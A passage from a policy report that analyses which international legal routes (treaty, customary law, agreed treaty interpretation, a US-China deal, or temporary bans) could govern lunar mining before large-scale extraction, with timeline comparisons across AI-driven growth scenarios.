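The clearest difference is whether the leading powers wanted a binding text. Washington and Moscow both wanted one in 1966 and 1986. The United States held up the Antarctic protocol in the summer of 1991, but negotiators finished it within months once President George Bush accepted its ban on mining. On space mining, the United States sees no need for further binding agreements, while Russia wants stricter rules than the Americans would accept. China would also have to agree, whereas in 1966 there was no third space power.

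It also matters whether anyone expects to lose money. On this point, space mining falls between the Outer Space Treaty and the seabed. No government has income from lunar mining to protect, but those that have passed mining laws have a fair idea of whether they would pay or receive royalties. That makes a ban like Antarctica's very unlikely.

States accepted duties to notify, consult and refrain from certain acts much faster than they accepted licensing bodies or shared revenue, so a rule limited to such duties may be agreed sooner. In 1972 the United States proposed sixty days' notice of lunar missions. It told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that it had made several submissions about its lunar missions since 2024 under Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, in which states agree to inform the UN of their activities. A binding duty to announce mining plans would add little to its commitments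 under the Artemis Accords. Of the proposals under discussion in Vienna, such a duty most resembles the texts that states agreed quickly, though it would not settle who owns lunar ice.

Existing wording helped negotiators in both of the fastest cases. The draft principles could supply wording for binding rules, as the 1963 declaration did for the Outer Space Treaty, at least on notification and the supervision of companies. They would be much less useful on ownership and benefit-sharing if negotiators reach consensus by leaving those subjects out.

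An accident on the Moon would probably have an effect closer to Cosmos 954's than to Chernobyl's, because it would frighten few people on Earth. The sudden growth of an AI-run industry could alarm every government at once, but it might also convince the leading one that it no longer needed an agreement. In 1986 the Soviet Union wanted to regain the trust it had lost over Chernobyl, a motive that a country pulling ahead in space would not have.

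The number of states negotiating only partly explains how long agreement takes. About twenty voting states took six years to negotiate the Antarctic minerals convention, while experts from some sixty countries drafted the Chernobyl conventions in four weeks. COPUOS's 110 members slow its meetings, but a smaller committee that included the United States and Russia would still face their disagreement over extraction. Voting would not resolve that disagreement either. The United States was outvoted at the law of the sea conference in 1982, and it took more than another decade to reach a convention that most industrial countries would join.

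A low threshold for ratification has the same limitation. A mining treaty that needed only three or five ratifications could enter into force within months without binding anyone who mines. The Outer Space Treaty needed only five, but they had to include the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom. A similar clause naming the United States and China might delay a mining treaty for years, but once in force, the treaty would bind the two countries most likely to compete for the same ice.

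## Which legal routes could finish before large-scale extraction

A legal route counts as finished here when a binding rule on mining applies to the states most likely to mine, which means at least the United States and China. Five routes could produce such a rule. They differ in substance as well as speed, and some of the quickest would mainly confirm that mining is allowed.

### A resolution in 2027, then a treaty

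This route continues the talks in Vienna. The General Assembly would adopt the draft principles in late 2027, COPUOS would give a working group a new mandate to write a treaty, and states would then ratify it. They would probably write a separate treaty rather than amend the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking* (2019), Brian Israel, a former lawyer at the US State Department, compares the Outer Space Treaty to a constitution, with broad principles that states apply to new activities but are unlikely to amend.

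The Outer Space Institute's open letter *Multilateral Agreement on Space Resource Utilization* (2020) urged states to have the General Assembly ask COPUOS to negotiate such a treaty "with all deliberate speed". Three Nobel laureates, several former Canadian foreign ministers and the Chinese space lawyer Wang Guoyu signed the letter. COPUOS set up its working group the next year, but asked it only for recommended principles.

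A new mandate needs consensus, so any member can block it. The United States would almost certainly block one at present. It told the Legal Subcommittee in April 2026 that it needs no further binding agreements. Even members that want to cooperate can be slow to agree on a plan. Martinez reports that a COPUOS group on the long-term sustainability of space activities failed to settle its work plan in June 2026 and will try again in February 2027.

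Supporters of a treaty can cite one text, the preamble of the United Nations draft principles. It refers to the Pact for the Future, a 2024 General Assembly resolution, on the role of COPUOS in discussing "new frameworks" for space resources. But a duty to discuss frameworks is much weaker than a duty to negotiate a treaty.

Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, considers new space treaties politically unrealistic because too many national interests compete and governments are retreating from multilateral rules. This is too strong as a general claim about treaties, since the high seas biodiversity treaty entered into force in January 2026, but it does describe the American position on space.

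The General Assembly could avoid the consensus rule by voting. In December 2016 it voted to open talks on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. States adopted the text in July 2017, after less than four months of talks, and it entered into force in January 2021. No nuclear-armed state has joined. A space mining treaty made this way could also be quick, but it might not bind any of the states that mine.

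If talks opened at the Legal Subcommittee's April 2028 session and took 7.4 years, the median for past attempts at binding rules, a treaty would be in force in 2035. If they took 12.3 years, the median for attempts that dealt with resources, it would be in force in 2040.

National laws could impose binding duties on companies sooner. Israel recalls that COPUOS spent a decade negotiating principles on observing the Earth from satellites, which divided countries much as mining does now. The General Assembly adopted the principles unanimously in 1986, and in 1992 the United States passed a law extending them to private American operators. Governments could do the same with mining principles, although parliaments could later repeal those laws.

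### Customary law

Customary international law can form without states signing a treaty. It requires state practice and acceptance of that practice as law, meaning that states believe the law requires or permits it. Practice includes legislation and official statements as well as physical acts. The International Court of Justice held in 1969 that a custom can form in a short time, but only if practice is extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests the rule especially affects. For lunar mining, those states would include the United States and China.

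A state can exempt itself from a new custom by objecting openly while the custom is forming and continuing to object. The International Law Association (2000), a body of international lawyers, accepted this exemption in its report on how custom forms. The exemption makes custom a poor way to restrain a major power. The 2020 White House order to reject the Moon Agreement as custom protects this exemption for the United States. Russia could use the same exemption against a custom that allowed mining.

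In 1965 the space lawyer Bin Cheng proposed that custom could form much faster. He argued that its only essential element is acceptance as law, and that state practice is merely evidence of that acceptance. A General Assembly resolution could therefore record an "instant" custom on the day states adopted it, even though the resolution itself is not binding. Cheng did not think the UN's early space resolutions were binding.

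His theory remains controversial. Krivokapić objects in *On the Issue of So-Called “Instant” Customs in International Law* that an instant rule contradicts the nature of custom. The International Law Association accepts that a resolution may create custom merely by its adoption, but very exceptionally, when support is almost unanimous and the supporters clearly intend to lay down a legal rule. Lee and Freeland (2003) follow the more usual view that a provision of a resolution counts as custom if it restates an existing custom, or if practice and acceptance later build up around it. Steven Freeland now chairs the working group in Vienna.

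The draft principles would fail even Cheng's test if they kept the preamble clause stating that they create no binding rights or obligations, because states cannot easily accept a rule as law when the text containing it disclaims legal force. Without the clause, it could be argued that the principles pass. The word "should" would not necessarily rule this out, since the 1963 declaration also used the wording "should be guided by" for its principles, and some of those became law.

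The Artemis Accords are mixed evidence of customary law. Their signatories call them a political commitment, so a government that respects a safety zone is not showing that it feels legally obliged to. The sentence on extraction is stronger evidence because it expresses a view of what Article II means, and a government can state a legal opinion in a non-binding text. The Secure World Foundation's *Non-Legally Binding Political Commitments On Space Arms Control Norms* (2023) examines how political commitments on weapons could lead to treaties or custom, so the Accords' non-binding form does not rule out a later binding rule. But the 78 signatories do not include China or Russia, so their support falls well short of virtually uniform practice.

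National mining laws are better evidence, since passing a law is itself state practice and these laws assert a right, but there are only four of them. If every state came to accept these laws' position, the resulting custom would require other countries to tolerate extraction, while miners would owe no royalty and face no limit on tonnage. A custom of limiting extraction could develop only if states able to mine held back and said that the law required them to.

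A duty to announce missions is the rule of customary international law most likely to bind miners. In April 2026, the United States called on all members to be as open about their lunar missions as the Accords' signatories, according to the United Nations transcript. China would have to join in for the duty to become customary law, and the duty would add only a little to Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty.

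The fastest plausible precedent for a rule of customary international law is the freedom to fly satellites over other countries. No state protested when Sputnik did so in 1957, and states had accepted the freedom by 1963. Coastal states' rights over the continental shelf took about thirteen years, from an American proclamation in 1945 to a 1958 convention that the International Court of Justice later treated as reflecting custom or something close to it. Both rules gave most of the states concerned something they wanted, so six to thirteen years from the first working mine is an optimistic estimate for a customary rule on space resources.

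### Agreed practice under the Outer Space Treaty

States could also make the Outer Space Treaty more precise by agreeing on what it means. Article 31(3)(b) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives weight to later practice that "establishes the agreement of the parties" on a treaty's interpretation. An agreed reading of Article II of the Outer Space Treaty would need no ratification, because the parties have already ratified the treaty. An objecting state might be exempt from a customary rule but not from an agreed reading, although its objection alone could prevent the agreement.

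The International Court of Justice applied this strictly in a 2014 case on Japanese whaling. Australia relied on resolutions of the International Whaling Commission that discouraged killing whales for research. The court refused to treat them as an agreed interpretation of the whaling convention, because the commission had adopted many of them without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's.

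Scholars disagree about whether the Artemis Accords could meet the test. Aaron Boley and Michael Byers, who direct the Outer Space Institute, warned in *Science* in October 2020 that the Accords might. They argued that if many states signed and others stayed silent, the American reading of the treaty could become the accepted one. Silence can count as agreement when the situation calls for a response.

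Israel's essay gives reasons to doubt that this has happened. He distinguishes three positions. The "constrained" position is the long-standing American reading of Article II. The "preclusive" position rules out any use of space resources until states make a law allowing it, and the "maximalist" position lets governments grant property rights in the ground itself. He knows of no state that considers the maximalist position compatible with the treaty, though some supporters of the American mining law promoted it.

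Israel finds that the 2015 American act does not expressly choose between the positions. The act implies only that some extraction is lawful, and leaves the executive branch to decide which missions comply with the treaty. He expects national laws of this kind to produce good-faith readings that differ from country to country, with no court that has authority to choose between them. These readings count as state practice, but they do not yet show that states agree on what the treaty means.

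The National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025) records that some members called national mining laws incompatible with Article II, while others defended them. As long as governments keep raising this objection in Vienna, the outcome Boley and Byers warn about remains a risk rather than the present law. The Accords can still carry some weight, because a tribunal may consider practice shared by only some parties as a supplementary aid to interpretation.

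The quickest version of this route would use the draft principles. If all the parties to the Outer Space Treaty supported a sentence about extraction and meant it as an interpretation of the treaty, it would count as one even though the rest of the text was non-binding. Principle 2(E) is the obvious candidate, but COPUOS members would have to agree on it and delete the half of the preamble clause that protects their existing rights and obligations. Treaty parties outside COPUOS would also have to accept the interpretation when the resolution reached the General Assembly.

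An agreed interpretation of the Outer Space Treaty could restrain miners to some extent. States might agree, for instance, that taking ice is lawful but that keeping everyone else out of a whole deposit is appropriation by occupation. They could not plausibly interpret the treaty as requiring royalties or creating a licensing body, because it mentions neither.

The Assembly could record agreement by the end of 2027. If members failed to agree by then and spent another decade on the question, as long as they spent on observing the Earth from space, agreement would take until the end of 2037.

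### A deal between the United States and China

Two governments can negotiate faster than 110, and these two are likely to want the same sites near the Moon's south pole. They could agree on notice before landing, a maximum size for safety zones, or a yearly limit on what each side extracts, and no other government could veto the agreement.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best precedent for opening such a deal to others later. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the text in Moscow in eleven days that July. The treaty, whose ban on nuclear tests includes those in space, entered into force in October. More than a hundred states eventually joined, though France and China refused. Diplomats had been arguing over a test ban since the 1950s, however, so negotiations on a subject the two sides have barely discussed may take longer.

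The Outer Space Treaty took 1.2 years from the opening of talks in the Legal Subcommittee in 1966 to its entry into force. The subcommittee had met on American initiative, according to a United Nations record of the talks. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which required both sides to accept numerical limits on weapons, took 2.9 years from the opening of talks in November 1969 to its entry into force. A mining deal with tonnage limits would be more like the missile treaty.

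Both governments would have to want an agreement, and in the United States a treaty also needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. A president could avoid the Senate vote by using an executive agreement, as Richard Nixon did in 1972 when he agreed with the Soviet Union on ways to prevent naval incidents. The law restricting NASA's dealings with China would make technical cooperation harder, but it does not stop American diplomats from negotiating.

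In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill considers a joint American and Chinese project to build advanced AI politically infeasible at present, but sees some grounds for hope. After long hostility, Britain and France became allies in the early 1900s, and Egypt and Israel became partners in the late 1970s. He also thinks industrial growth is easier to restrain by agreement than software, because it is slower and other countries can see it. For example, one side could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and keep to that limit only if the other did the same.

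A deal between two states does not bind a third, so a company licensed in Luxembourg could legally ignore one between the United States and China. But the company would need a rocket able to deliver heavy machinery to the Moon, and few other countries are likely to have one soon. The two governments could therefore refuse launches that broke their rules.

A deal that two powers wrote and then offered to everyone else would repeat the exclusion that Van Eijk found in the 1966 talks, and other states might resent it. They would probably still be better off than in an unregulated contest, but they would have little influence over whether the deal shared any benefits.

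### If-then agreements and temporary bans

Governments that refuse limits on mining today might accept limits that start only if mining becomes very large. MacAskill proposes two triggers for such an if-then agreement, the start of an intelligence explosion and a space economy 1% the size of Earth's. Once triggered, the agreement might ban some uses of space resources or require multilateral approval for them.

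The 1% trigger depends on what counts as the space economy. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, valued the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, mostly from satellite services and equipment on Earth. World output was about $110 trillion, so by that definition the space economy already exceeded 0.5% of world output without any mining. A boom in satellite internet could trigger the agreement by itself.

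If the trigger counted only what is produced off Earth, it would instead come too late. A million-tonne mine in icy soil would produce 50,000 tonnes of water a year, worth $50 billion at $1,000 a kilogram. That is less than a twentieth of 1% of world output. If the value of production doubled every year and Earth's economy stood still, the trigger would come more than four years after large-scale extraction began. If Earth's economy were also growing quickly, it would come even later.

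The start of an intelligence explosion would give much earlier warning. In the short scenario, AI does nearly all research in 2028, ten years before large-scale extraction. But the start of an explosion is harder to verify, since even METR's study inside Anthropic produced only a wide range of estimates. Few governments would let a foreign inspector halt their mining industry on such imprecise evidence.

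A tonnage trigger would be easier to check. If obligations began once any operator processed 1,000 tonnes a year, growth from there to a million tonnes would take about ten doublings, or five years in the short scenario, ten in the middle one and twenty in the long one. That warning would be useful only if states had already agreed on what to do once the trigger was reached. If the agreement only started new talks, as the Moon Agreement does, all five years in the short scenario would pass before a typical treaty entered into force.

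Someone would still have to measure the tonnage. UNOOSA could collect reports from governments, but according to Martinez it already struggles to keep its register of space objects up to date. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets parties visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable notice. American and Chinese inspectors could use that right to check each other's mines, and satellites in lunar orbit could track how much ground the machines had dug. Free-floating factories would need a separate rule, since Article XII does not clearly cover them.

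A temporary ban, or moratorium, avoids the trigger by preventing large-scale mining. The General Assembly tried this for the deep seabed in December 1969. It voted 62 to 28, with 28 abstentions, to declare that states should not exploit the seabed until they had agreed on an international regime. The United States voted against the declaration and did not consider itself bound by it.

Governments can also bind themselves by public declaration. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was legally bound by its public promise to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, even though it had signed no treaty to that effect. If the United States and China each declared, clearly intending to be bound, that they would let no one under their control process more than 1,000 tonnes a year, a limit could exist the same day, but each would worry that the other might find a reason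 to withdraw. Political pledges can also spread quickly. The United States promised in April 2022 not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, and that December 155 states voted for a resolution supporting such a commitment, although China and Russia voted against it.

MacAskill wants major new rules to expire unless states renew them, because nobody yet knows the best way to use space resources. The rules could expire after 20 calendar years, close to the 19 that Thomas Jefferson proposed for every law, or after the world's computers had done a certain amount of work. Under the second option, a decade's worth of AI thinking would count as a decade even if it took a month.

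A mining ban could last for a fixed number of years or until a set amount of computing had been done, and both options have problems. A 20-year ban that began in 2029 would still be in force when extraction began in the short scenario, but would expire seven years before extraction in the middle one. A ban tied to computing would expire sooner the faster AI progressed, which might be when countries less ready to mine most wanted it. The renewal rule matters as much as the expiry date, because if renewal requires unanimity, the state readiest to mine could end the ban by not agreeing to renew it.

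MacAskill's precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements in 1964. Talks on permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements came into force in 1973. MacAskill thinks the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join a system in which the United States had most of the technology. An American company held 61% of the shares at first, so the other countries had good reason to want a second negotiation.

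However, countries that joined Intelsat got telephone and television links, while a mining ban would offer them only protection from mining by others. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped found a rival organisation in 1971. Nine years is still a reasonable allowance for replacing a temporary arrangement with a permanent one.

### What a 2027 space conference could carry

UNISPACE IV, the proposed UN space conference, would fall in the same year as the working group's deadline. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document*, a draft plan from May 2025, included space resources among its themes, along with debris, space traffic and lunar coordination. It suggested dates of 12 to 23 July 2027, in square brackets. The conference would be a special session of COPUOS, open to every UN member, and would last up to ten days.

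In June 2026 members left it to a silence procedure to decide whether to hold the conference, and the outcome was to go to the General Assembly that autumn, according to the United Nations transcript. Martinez adds that Austria had offered a substantial sum to host it but that other members would still have to cover a shortfall. China wanted all the conference documents to give priority to developing countries, which could reopen the dispute over that term.

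If the conference went ahead on those dates, ministers could endorse finished principles three months after the Legal Subcommittee's April session. They could also call for a treaty mandate, which would help the first route by committing governments at a higher level than their Vienna delegates. American and Chinese ministers could announce talks or matching declarations there. The conference would presumably work by consensus because it would be a session of COPUOS, so an American objection could still block agreement. Earlier UNISPACE conferences produced declarations and recommendations, and ten days spread over several themes is too little time to write a treaty.

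### The routes set against the scenarios

The comparison below is this report's own calculation. The margin is the number of years from when the rule takes effect to when large-scale extraction begins, so a negative margin means the rule comes too late. In the short scenario, for example, extraction begins about 2038.6. Treaty talks that open in April 2028 and last 7.4 years finish at 2035.7, which leaves a margin of 2.9 years.

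| Route | Assumed start | Years needed | Margin, short (2038) | Margin, middle (2056) | Margin, long (2091) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resolution, then treaty | April 2028 | 7.4 to 12.3 | +3 to −2 | +21 to +16 | +56 to +51 |
| Customary law | First 100 tonnes at work (2032, 2043 or 2065) | 6 to 13 | +1 to −6 | +7 to 0 | +21 to +14 |
| Agreed reading of the Outer Space Treaty | End of 2027 | 0 to 10 | +11 to +1 | +28 to +18 | +64 to +54 |
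| Deal between the United States and China | January 2029 | 1.2 to 2.9 | +8 to +7 | +26 to +24 | +61 to +60 |
| Temporary ban, then permanent rules | January 2029 | 0 to 9 | +10 to +1 | +27 to +18 | +63 to +54 |

January 2029, when the next American presidential term begins, is an assumption about when the American position might change. For the temporary ban, zero years means declarations that take effect immediately, and nine years is how long Intelsat took to reach permanent agreements. A ban that held would also delay the start of extraction, so the ban's margins understate the time it would provide.

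The table compares timelines and assumes that the necessary states consent at every step. If they do, any of the five routes could finish before extraction begins in the middle or long scenario, though customary law might only just do so. In the short scenario, a treaty negotiated at the pace of past resource agreements would finish two years after extraction begins. The routes with the most time to spare in that scenario are the ones that depend most on the United States and China agreeing with each other, or on Russia dropping its objection to extraction.

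### Which assumption changes the answer most

The next calculation starts from the middle scenario and a treaty that takes 12.3 years, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Extraction begins | Treaty in force | Margin in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2056.3 | 2040.6 | 15.7 |
| The operator starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, not 100 | 2053.0 | 2040.6 | 12.4 |
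| The first machinery takes four years to develop, not eight | 2052.3 | 2040.6 | 11.7 |
| Machinery doubles every six months, not every year | 2049.6 | 2040.6 | 9.0 |
| AI does nearly all research in 2028, not 2035 | 2049.3 | 2040.6 | 8.7 |
| The treaty takes 21 years, like the law of the sea convention | 2056.3 | 2049.3 | 7.0 |
| Machinery doubles every month | 2044.1 | 2040.6 | 3.5 |
| Talks open only when the first 100 tonnes are at work | 2056.3 | 2055.3 | 1.0 |

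None of these changes alone makes the treaty late. The date on which talks open matters most and is the one governments control, but it is likely to slip. Israel expects states to return to multilateral lawmaking on space resources once operations at scale look possible and enough spacefaring states see a practical need for it. That prediction is sensible, and waiting that long would use up nearly all of the margin.

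If talks start only once the first mine is working, the date of advanced AI doesn't affect how long before or after large-scale extraction a treaty is finished, because earlier AI brings forward the mine and the talks by the same amount. The gap depends on how fast the mining machinery grows and how long the treaty takes. If the machinery doubles every six months, a treaty that takes 12.3 years would be finished nearly six years after large-scale extraction began, whether advanced AI arrived in 2028 or 2050.

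In the short scenario, the result depends much more on the assumptions. The same treaty would come into force two years after extraction began, but it would be in time if it took 7.4 years, if the first machinery took eight years to develop, or if the machinery doubled once a year. If the machinery doubled every month, extraction would begin in early 2033, more than seven years before the treaty came into force. Even then, a deal between the United States and China that took 2.9 years from January 2029 would be in force about a year before extraction began.

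These numbers also give a latest starting date for talks. In the short scenario, talks on a treaty that takes 12.3 years would have had to start by spring 2026, and talks on one that takes 7.4 years would have to start by early 2031. Talks on a deal between the United States and China could in theory wait until autumn 2035. By then the first operator would have about 18,000 tonnes of machinery on the Moon, and its government might see little reason to bargain.
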